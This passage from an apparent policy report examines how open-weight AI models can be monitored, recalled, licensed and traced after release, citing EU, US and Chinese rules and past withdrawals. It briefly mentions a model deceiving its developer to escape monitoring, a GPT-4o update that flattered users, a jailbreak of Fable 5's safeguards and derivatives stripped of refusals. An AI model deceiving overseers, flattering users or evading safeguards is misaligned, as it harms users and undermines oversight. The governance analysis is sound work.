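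- the company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The code lets companies ignore small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If they are unsure, for example because they lack information about the reference model, they must leave a wide safety margin.

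These conditions are hard to meet for a developer that has hosted one model and wants to publish the weights of another with the same benchmark scores. Users can strip the safeguards from the published model, and under the code, both the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards count as possible sources of systemic risk. The developer could hardly claim that publication makes no difference unless the hosted model would have been acceptably safe without its safeguards. One of the developer's earlier open-weight models would be a better reference.

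A competitor's open-weight model is a less promising choice. The code presumes that a company knows another developer's model well enough if it has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Downloading the weights doesn't provide the rest of that information, such as details of the training data.

The waiver removes the duty to give evaluators access, but not the duty to monitor. The waiver can also lapse. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

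### What good monitoring consists of

The code's glossary explains "appropriate" partly in terms of best practice and the state of the art, neither of which is well settled for monitoring after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the work in March as NIST AI 800-4. They started with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the collection to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

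They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether its service is consistent across the machines that run it;
- human factors, such as whether people find the system transparent;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with rules;
- large-scale impacts on people.

The categories describe what to check, so a single category can involve more than one of the four kinds of monitoring used here. Checking security, for example, could involve both observing use and retesting the model. None of the categories covers monitoring a model's spread, because Rao and colleagues considered only AI systems and the components they interact with directly, and left out how models spread.

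Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods ranging from field studies to incident monitoring. They reported difficulty detecting gradual changes in a system's behaviour, identifying deception by a model, and keeping logs when a system runs on many machines. Companies that host their own models have these problems too, so measuring an open-weight provider against perfect monitoring would be unfair. Hosted providers still have an advantage, because they at least have logs to study while the methods improve.

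### Reporting incidents in the EU

Commitment 9 of the code sets out how companies should track and report serious incidents. They must consider the methods in Measure 3.5 and look through sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users, and for businesses that modify or build on the model, to report incidents to the company or the authorities. Open-weight providers can do all of this.

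The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. It must then provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

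In the hospital case, the provider may learn of the attack from the news without learning that its model wrote the malware. The two-day reporting period would not have started yet. If investigators later recover the attacker's computer and identify the model, the provider can still report on time. But the final report should include a root cause analysis with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and those are on the attacker's computer. The provider wouldn't be in breach for lacking them, because the code calls for information only to the best of the provider's knowledge. The AI Office would learn less than it would about a hosted model.

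### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote the vetoed SB 1047. It has no shutdown duty, but it requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

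The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and publishing a model's weights affects them differently. The first is death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to the weights, or from their unauthorised modification or theft. This hardly arises once the developer has let everyone download and modify them. The second is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer would normally notice this only on machines it runs. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Both can happen on anyone's computer, and the developer might learn of them from the press or the police.

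SB 53 also lets the public report incidents to the state, so the state may hear of an incident before the developer does. That matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The law doesn't require developers to search for incidents involving copies that other people run. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they choose the methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on detection, triage, investigation and external reporting.

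Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference on incidents is that developers have 72 hours to report them instead of 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. For an open-weight developer, meeting the shorter deadline depends more on staffing than on access, because the developer can contact a regulator within three days of learning about an incident, wherever the model ran.

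Both laws have a much higher computing threshold than the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B falls well below that higher threshold, so a serious incident involving the model could be reportable in the EU but not in California or New York.

### China's Framework 3.0

China's standards committee issued Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the national internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework isn't binding law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

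The framework acknowledges weaknesses in both closed and open release. The safeguards of closed models are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Users can remove, weaken or circumvent the safeguards of open-source models, a term that TC260 uses broadly, and a developer cannot deliver a fix to every copy. The 2025 version of the framework had already responded to the global spread of open models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

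Officials expect companies in general to build safety requirements into every step from design to operation and retirement, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, said it combines assessments at set stages with emergency tests. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. An open-source provider can have its model tested in all these ways, but it can apply the requirements on operation only to services it runs.

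Companies that build services on somebody else's model have their own duties. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry criticised firms that relied on the official filing already made for an underlying model. The bureau said that a firm offering a service to the public must register it and assess its security independently. Its example was a firm that uses the model through an API, but the same reasoning seems to apply to one that runs downloaded weights.

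China may later require more of the original developer. *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, supports open models but calls for vulnerability disclosure, notification of major incidents and governance of derivatives after release. It does not specify who should be responsible for each. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

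### What "continuous" demands

The code says that companies will "continuously" assess systemic risks along the entire model lifecycle. Under Measure 1.2, a company carries out light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. A trigger can be a date, a stage of development, a change in who has access, or a change in the tools or computing power available to the model. The company combines the results with its monitoring and incident reports, and looks more closely if they are worrying. It doesn't have to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. These details suggest that "continuously" doesn't require a constant flow of data from every running copy, which no open-weight provider could obtain.

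A company must also update its report to the AI Office on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months. No six-monthly update is required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. An open-weight provider can't rely on the first exception just because the published weights stay the same, since "affordances" include the tools and computing power that other people give the model.

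The other texts don't require a constant feed of data either. Article 72 requires systematic data collection over a system's lifetime, but deployers can supply the data periodically. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties in response to incidents. Framework 3.0, as Li described it, relies on tests at set stages and in emergencies. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, "potentially" continuous, and list how often it is best to monitor among the questions experts have yet to answer.

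Repeated checks suit published models far better than a live feed, because a provider can retest its model every six months, or whenever a popular new tool for it appears, without knowing who has a copy. But a trigger such as "a material change in how people use the model" works only if the provider can notice the change. If a criminal group adopts the model and does not discuss it in public, that trigger will not prompt a new test until somebody traces the harm back to the model.

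## What happens when published weights are withdrawn

Several developers have published a model's weights and later deleted them. Each time, other people had already made copies, which remained easy to find. The table compares four such deletions with a case in which Google closed a website but left the weights up, and with two hosted models that their developers successfully withdrew.

| Model | How long it had been available | Reason the developer gave | What people could still get |
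|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2, text models from Microsoft (April 2024) | A few hours | A missed safety test | Re-uploads, derivatives and a hosted version |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from Runway (August 2024) | Nearly two years | Planned retirement of old models | Identical copies |
| VibeVoice 7B, a speech model from Microsoft (September 2025) | About ten days | Uses Microsoft had not intended | Copies of the weights and code |
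| Gemma 3, a family of models from Google (October 2025) | About seven months | Preventing confusion | The official weights and API |
| Mage-Flow, an image model from Microsoft (July 2026) | Probably a few weeks at most | None | Identical and converted copies |
| GPT-4o update, hosted by OpenAI (April 2025) | Four days | Excessive flattery | The previous version |
| Fable 5, hosted by Anthropic (June 2026) | Three days | A government order | Anthropic's other models |

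### WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

In mid-April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. They said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful output. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication. So Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because a test was missing, not because anyone had found a particular danger. The team promised to republish it once the test was done.

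Several people downloaded the model in those few hours and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for its customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service almost as Microsoft was deleting it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reported the company's own toxicity test and invited readers to try the model anyway. In May 2024 someone published a derivative altered to refuse fewer requests, and the hosting company Featherless still offered it in June 2026 (*WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated*, 2024).

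The withdrawal also affected older models unrelated to the missed test. Hugging Face announced that the author had made all the WizardLM models and datasets private. Together they had more than 100,000 downloads a month, and Hugging Face warned that some demonstrations built on them would stop working.

In late August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, which turns text into speech and can imitate a voice from a short recording. On 5 September, Microsoft announced that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code for generating speech (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). It also removed the largest model, with about seven billion weights, from Hugging Face. A smaller version stayed up, and Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face later showed about 35,000 downloads for it.

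AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page for an unofficial copy, traces the large model to an upload on 4 September, a day before the date it gives for Microsoft's deletion. The studio added the missing code from another community copy. A year later the model was easier to use than at its release, because Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* repackaged the weights for one of the most popular software libraries for running models. That version came with instructions for cloning a voice.

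Microsoft (2025) initially said it was disabling the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could never meet that condition for copies on other people's computers, and the current statement no longer mentions it. Microsoft had more control over its next release, a speech model published in December 2025 with ready-made voices. AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft withheld the component users would need to make new ones.

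### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mage-Flow

Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been public since 2022, on 29 August 2024. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had reported that LAION, a collection of image links used to train it and many other models, included links to images of child sexual abuse. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted developers to stop distributing models that could still produce abuse images.

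Runway described the deletion as a "planned deprecation" of models that it no longer maintained. Writers in IEEE Spectrum, who had been asking companies why they still supplied the model, thought it had disappeared "seemingly in response to our questions". Both accounts could be true, but a company that describes a deletion as routine gives people who already have the model no reason to stop using it.

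Runway deleted its original model file, but Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a copy with the same checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. The copy can generate exactly the same images as the original. Comfy-Org says that it keeps the model for testing older software, although newer models have long surpassed it.

Mage-Flow, a model that creates and edits images, disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face pages around the end of July 2026, apparently without a public explanation. M-vdBerg posted an unmodified copy, *Mage-Flow*, that had been downloaded before the removal. According to Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, versions converted for other software were also still available, including some for ordinary home computers. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* is one of these converted versions.

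### Gemma: the website closed, the weights stayed

Google responded to a complaint about Gemma by restricting the hosted model instead of the published one. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, with links to made-up news articles. On 31 October, Google said it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, "to prevent confusion", according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*. Google said the site was meant for developers, not the general public.

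Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* notes that the weights remained available for download. Removing Gemma from AI Studio made it harder for a casual user to ask it about a politician, but did not change the weights or their tendency to make things up. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) records that Blackburn wrote to Google again three weeks later, dissatisfied with its response.

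### Two hosted models taken back

OpenAI needed only a few days to replace a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and its own data that something was wrong. That night it limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

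Before the launch, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the test results looked good. That mistake was far easier to correct with a hosted model. If OpenAI had published the weights, users who liked being flattered could have kept the update.

Anthropic had to withdraw a model on a government's orders. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security specialists. On 12 June it received a US export control directive to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* announced that the company was disabling both for every customer. It had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable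 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a narrow weakness did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more requests that are harmless.

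The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, with the new classifier applied to all users. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have cut off foreign users who had copies, or made anyone install the classifier, which is separate from the model. A hosted provider also has more freedom to act on weak evidence, because it can reverse a mistaken suspension.

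### What deleting a page does

Deleting the download page ends the official supply and breaks software that fetches the model automatically from that address. This can affect many users at once because programmers often write the address into their code. After Runway deleted its page, the forum user aki0327 wrote in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* that they could no longer download the model for a training project, and asked for access. Someone replied with a link to another page with the same contents.

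Deletion therefore mainly stops people who would have come across the model by chance. If a model's main danger is careless use, deletion could prevent a good deal of harm.

A missing page is also a poor warning. Users can see that something has changed, but not whether the model is dangerous or merely old, and anyone who already has a copy may never visit the page again. A developer can warn people better by removing the files and leaving an explanation in their place, as Microsoft did for VibeVoice. Microsoft did not do this for Mage-Flow, whose official pages returned errors.

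Deletion sometimes leads people to make more copies. After Mage-Flow disappeared, users advised each other to back up the code that Microsoft had left on GitHub. Advance notice gives people more time to copy a model. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people, it gave their uploaders a short period before removing them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

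The copies can be less trustworthy than the original. M-vdBerg states on the Mage-Flow page that the files are identical to Microsoft's, but the line for the official version number is still an unfilled placeholder. A user who never had the original has to trust the uploader that nobody has tampered with the files. Withdrawal can therefore push careful users towards riskier sources.

The developer may have no legal grounds to make anyone remove the copies. Microsoft released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute them. M-vdBerg offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks, but the licence does not require this. Meta had stronger legal grounds when someone leaked the weights of its LLaMA model in March 2023, because it had licensed them only to approved researchers. It sent takedown notices to websites that helped people download the weights,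 but other copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks.

### How one re-upload restores supply

Suppose a developer publishes a model and deletes it five hours later, after 1,000 people have downloaded it. If each of them independently has a 0.5% chance of uploading it somewhere else, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^1000, which is more than 99%.

The developer now asks everyone to delete their copies, and 900 people do. People who plan to share a model are the least likely to delete it. If the 900 would never have uploaded it anyway, the remaining 100 each have a 5% chance of doing so, and the chance of at least one re-upload is still above 99%. If the 100 were instead just as likely to share the model as the 900, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

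One re-upload is enough to make a withdrawn model available again. If 1,000 people have copies and 900 of them delete theirs when asked, 100 copies remain. If someone then re-uploads the model and the new page gets 50 downloads an hour, there will be 1,000 copies again after 18 hours.

### Recalls of cars and consumer goods

Recalls of physical products are incomplete too. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners had taken in an average of about 65% of vehicles recalled from 2000 to 2008 for repair. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission gave a similar overall figure for consumer goods at a workshop in 2017, but that figure included stock still held by manufacturers and shops. Companies had corrected only about 6% of the products that consumers had already bought.

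The low figure for consumers probably understates how well recalls work, since many people throw away a cheap product without telling the manufacturer. Regulators treat recalls as worthwhile even when many owners never respond. This supports reading the AI Act's definition of recall as a duty to try, and it would be odd to hold a model provider to a higher standard of success than a carmaker.

The comparison fails in other ways, mainly because cars, unlike model weights, cannot be copied. A carmaker that repairs 900 of 1,000 faulty cars removes roughly 90% of the danger, and the number of faulty cars still on the road can only fall as they wear out. The developer in the example got 900 copies of the weights deleted, but by the following morning this had removed almost none of the danger.

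Car owners also have good reason to cooperate, because a faulty brake endangers them and their passengers. A model that helps people commit fraud or write malware mostly endangers others, and the user may want the feature that led to the recall. Finally, carmakers can usually find owners through vehicle registration records, while the developer of an open-weight model often has no list of users.

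### Safety updates

A developer that finds a flaw can publish corrected weights and urge users to switch. This resembles a rollback, except that each user decides whether to do so. Tse and colleagues warn that an unresolved flaw can spread widely when many applications depend on a few base models.

Users may keep an old version for ordinary reasons. AEmotion Studio offers an older edition of Microsoft's speech recognition model because the newer one, despite its cleaner interface, needs a version of a software library that does not yet work with the studio's other programs. Businesses that have tested a product with one set of weights may also hesitate to replace them, because new weights can change the product's behaviour in ways unrelated to the problem they fix.

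There are few good figures on how many users switch to a new version. A developer can count downloads of the new version but not the old copies that people stop using. Hugging Face counted about 649,000 downloads of Microsoft's newer real-time speech model, roughly 18 times as many as for the smaller VibeVoice model that stayed up. This suggests an attractive new release can draw users, though the two models do different jobs and one user can download a model many times.

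Updates work best against accidental harm. A hospital will want the corrected weights if it learns that its model gives wrong drug doses, but criminals have a reason to keep the old version once they learn that the next one refuses more requests.

### Licences that end and licences that do not

A licence that let a developer revoke permission could help it withdraw a model by making continued use illegal, but standard open-source licences don't allow this. Even a revocable licence would not be enough by itself. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such governance measures also need robust enforcement and technical ways of detecting misuse.

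Apache 2.0, one of the most common permissive licences (those that impose few conditions), makes its copyright permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The MIT licence has no such words, but open-source developers generally treat it as permanent too. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) cites WizardLM-2 as an example. Microsoft had released it under Apache 2.0, so people who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it after the company withdrew it.

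Under Meta's Llama licences, Meta may terminate the agreement if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. This power helps against a company that Meta catches using Llama for a prohibited purpose. It is much less useful for a recall, because a user who has followed the terms keeps the right to run a model even after Meta finds a serious flaw in it.

Some licences give the developer a right to restrict use of a model remotely, but the developer has no technical means of switching off ordinary downloaded weights. Google's Gemma terms reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if Google reasonably believes that a user is violating them. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, contains a similar right and asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model.

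Courts have rarely tested the use restrictions in these licences. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that they can create a "false sense of security", because developers may assume that users are obeying them. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it does not, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which gives it little power over someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to any terms.

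### A licence designed for recall

Gagnon and colleagues proposed "Modifiable" versions of standard licences, such as "M-Apache 2.0", which would give the developer the right to make everyone move to a newer version, add restrictions on use, or revoke the licence completely. They wanted the label to be conspicuous so that users would know the risk before building on the model.

The proposed conditions on withdrawal are meant to prevent abuse. The developer could withdraw a model only in good faith, to avoid harm or legal liability, and not to single out a competitor or start charging for a free model. It would have to treat all similarly placed users alike and give them time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the withdrawal notice.

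One example is a model that analyses body movements to prevent accidents at work. The developer learns that people are using it for mass surveillance based on how individuals walk, so it bans that use for everyone. If there prove to be too many possible abuses, it revokes the licence. In either case, users have 30 days to comply.

Under such a licence, Microsoft could have told OctoAI to stop offering WizardLM-2, and it would have had grounds to ask Hugging Face to remove the re-uploads. Large businesses would probably have obeyed, because they check their software for licence problems, but anonymous users would have been just as hard to reach.

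The proposal would also make open models less attractive to honest users. A company that builds a product on a revocable model could have 30 days to replace it, through no fault of its own. Gagnon and colleagues reply that companies should already check the licences of their components. That is good practice, but it doesn't ensure that a company can replace a model in time. A developer competing with Apache-licensed models would have good commercial reasons not to adopt a revocable licence unless a law required it.

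### Whether restrictions survive in derivatives

A revocation notice has to reach users of derivative models, some of whom may not know which model theirs came from. Experience with ordinary use restrictions is discouraging. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such restrictions remain visible as people modify a model and publish the result.

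They collected information on 2,142,823 public model pages on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, descriptions and names to identify 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. A program then searched each model's licence for ethical restrictions, such as a ban on military use or malware. They checked the program against 200 licences that they had also classified by hand with the help of a language model. Of the licences it flagged, 96% contained such restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that contained them.

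Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A fine-tuned version of an original model is one step away, and a compressed version of that fine-tuned model is two. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell with a half-life of 1.31 steps. Starting from 100%, that half-life would leave about 59% still showing one after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four.

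Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions applied to a model. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence information or information about one of its ancestors was missing, or if it was merged from models whose conflicting terms nobody had clearly resolved. At seven steps, only 9% of models were decidable. They define the "governance horizon" as the point where this share falls below 20%.

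The figure of seven steps may give too favourable an impression. Among models one step removed from the original, an inspector could determine whether the maker had accepted the original developer's terms in only 38% of cases. That share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a library of packages for the programming language Python. They began with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute derived software to keep its terms, and scored the licences of packages that depended on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. They attribute the difference to software packages listing the components they depend on in a form that computers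 can read. This explanation is plausible, but the two measurements differ, and the GPL's own terms may explain part of the result.

Xu and colleagues measured only what the public can see, and a restriction may still bind a user after someone has left it off a derivative's page. Their data also come from one website at one time. But a licence holder who wants to enforce a restriction first has to show that it applies, and a user who has never seen it cannot knowingly follow it. A revocation notice issued years after release would be even harder to pass on to users, because many people who made derivatives will have stopped maintaining their pages.

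The study also simulated rules that Hugging Face could introduce. Under one, models without licence information would inherit the strictest terms of the models they came from. This made no difference to the seven-step limit when the site enforced it for fewer than half of those models, partly because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to have a declared licence, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better. It raised the limit to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%, although the results at 75% ranged from eight steps to more than 30. Either rule would leave a record of the original developer's terms, but Apache 2.0 and MIT give the developer no right to take the model back.

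## Tracking how downloaded weights are used

A developer that wants to warn people about a flaw in a published model, or tell a regulator how people use it, first has to find the copies. It can't read users' prompts, but it can study download records and other people's published models, which mainly show where the model has spread. It can also study text found in public and misuse of hosted services, which give some idea of what people do with the model.

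### What a hosted developer's logs show

A developer that hosts its model can store every prompt and answer, link them to an account and search for patterns, such as many accounts asking for versions of the same fraudulent email. After an incident, it can look up what else the customer involved asked for. No available method gives developers nearly as much information about how downloaded weights are used.

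The logs still have gaps. Some developers that host their models agree not to keep certain business customers' prompts. An automatic filter may check those prompts as they arrive, but the developer can't review them if a problem emerges later. A company that builds an app on a hosted model may also send all its users' requests through one account, so the developer can identify the app but not its individual users.

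Criminals can also divide a task between services. One model might summarise a firm's public list of suppliers, a second might write a polite payment reminder and a third might translate it. Each request looks harmless, and no single company sees the whole fraud. Companies that host models therefore see only part of the misuse, and a developer that publishes its weights sees much less.

### Download counts and public derivatives

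Download counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are a poor guide to the number of users. One company's testing system may fetch the same model every night, while a university may download it once and run it for thousands of students. The counts also leave out copies that people get from other websites or from each other.

Developers can learn more about use from public derivatives, because people who upload them usually describe them. A developer can see, for example, that someone has adapted its model for medical questions or removed its refusals. Hugging Face has a field for naming the model a derivative came from, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. The site had 2.9 million model repositories (pages that each hold a model's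 files) in July 2026.

A search of these labels will miss many derivatives whose makers were careless and most of those whose makers had something to hide. It can't find a derivative that a company or a criminal group keeps private.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Ancestry tests are meant to identify a model's parent when no label names it. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the weights vary within each layer (one of the successive stages of a model's calculation) and compared the two models' curves. The correlation was 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from its website, and no neutral party could rerun it. Bin Adil and Aamir built a public tool, modelDNA, partly so that such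 disputes would no longer depend on volunteers.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the tool compares numbers from the same positions in two models. It calculates their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the two sets follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model of that size, the tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, which takes about two minutes. It combines the result with three other measurements and reports a match only if the estimated probability is at least 90%.

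Bin Adil and Aamir tested 15 models with well-documented parents against eight possible base models, giving 13 true pairs and 107 false ones. The tool found all the true pairs and wrongly matched none of the false ones. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even with no errors in 107 false pairs, the actual false-positive rate could be nearly 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 false pairs without an error.

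Other recent tests have also done well on small samples. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that first removes a pattern that training produces in all models of a similar design, then compares what is left. It correctly identified three related and seven unrelated public versions of Llama 2. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) covers more than 110 pairs of models and reports that one feature of the weights separates different model families, while another distinguishes close relatives built on the same base.

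Similarity alone doesn't show which of two models came first, which is often the point in dispute. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes using a third model from the same family as a point of comparison to work out the order. Release dates can help too, but a company may train a model long before publishing it.

Merged models have more than one parent. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average of the parents' weights, so modelDNA can estimate the proportions by finding the mixture that best fits the merged model's weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. This works only if the parents are among the candidates the user gives the tool.

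No test of this type can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may learn many of the original's abilities without inheriting any of its weights. It isn't a derivative in the sense used here, but if the original's developer were worried about a dangerous ability, they would still want to know whether the new model had learned it.

### Inferring ancestry from the answers

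If a company offers a derivative only through an API, outsiders can't inspect its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that doesn't require them. They send the suspect model and its supposed parent many short, random prompts and record how often both continue with the same word or word fragment. They then compare the suspect with a set of unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models, they conclude that it is a derivative.

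On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test identified 80–90% of the derivatives, and 5–10% of the models it flagged were not derivatives. All the models tested had at most four billion weights, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models.

Compression can make such comparisons harder. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that models consider likely. Similarity to the original model was 0.92 after compression to 8 bits per weight and 0.82 to 0.85 after compression to 4 bits. The highest similarity between two different models was 0.81, which leaves little room for error at 4 bits. The method also ranked the true base model among the top two candidates for all five models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on answers from its R1 model.

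Nikolić and colleagues mainly consider people who aren't trying to avoid detection. *Stemma* (2026), another test based on models' answers, makes the same assumption. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. Ancestry tests are therefore better at finding a derivative from a start-up that forgot to disclose its origin than one from a criminal who is carefully hiding it.

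### What a small error rate means for two million models

Suppose a developer checks two million repositories for derivatives of its model, using a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If nearly all the repositories are unrelated to the model, the test will wrongly flag about 2,000. The share of flagged repositories that are real derivatives depends on how many derivatives there are. The figures in the table are for a test that finds 90% of real derivatives.

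| Real derivatives among the two million | Real derivatives flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,900 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,999 | 69% |

A regulator that checked every repository against many base models would get more false matches. The modelDNA database contains 37 base models. At a false-match rate of 0.1% per comparison, checking all two million repositories against all 37 would produce up to 74,000 false matches.

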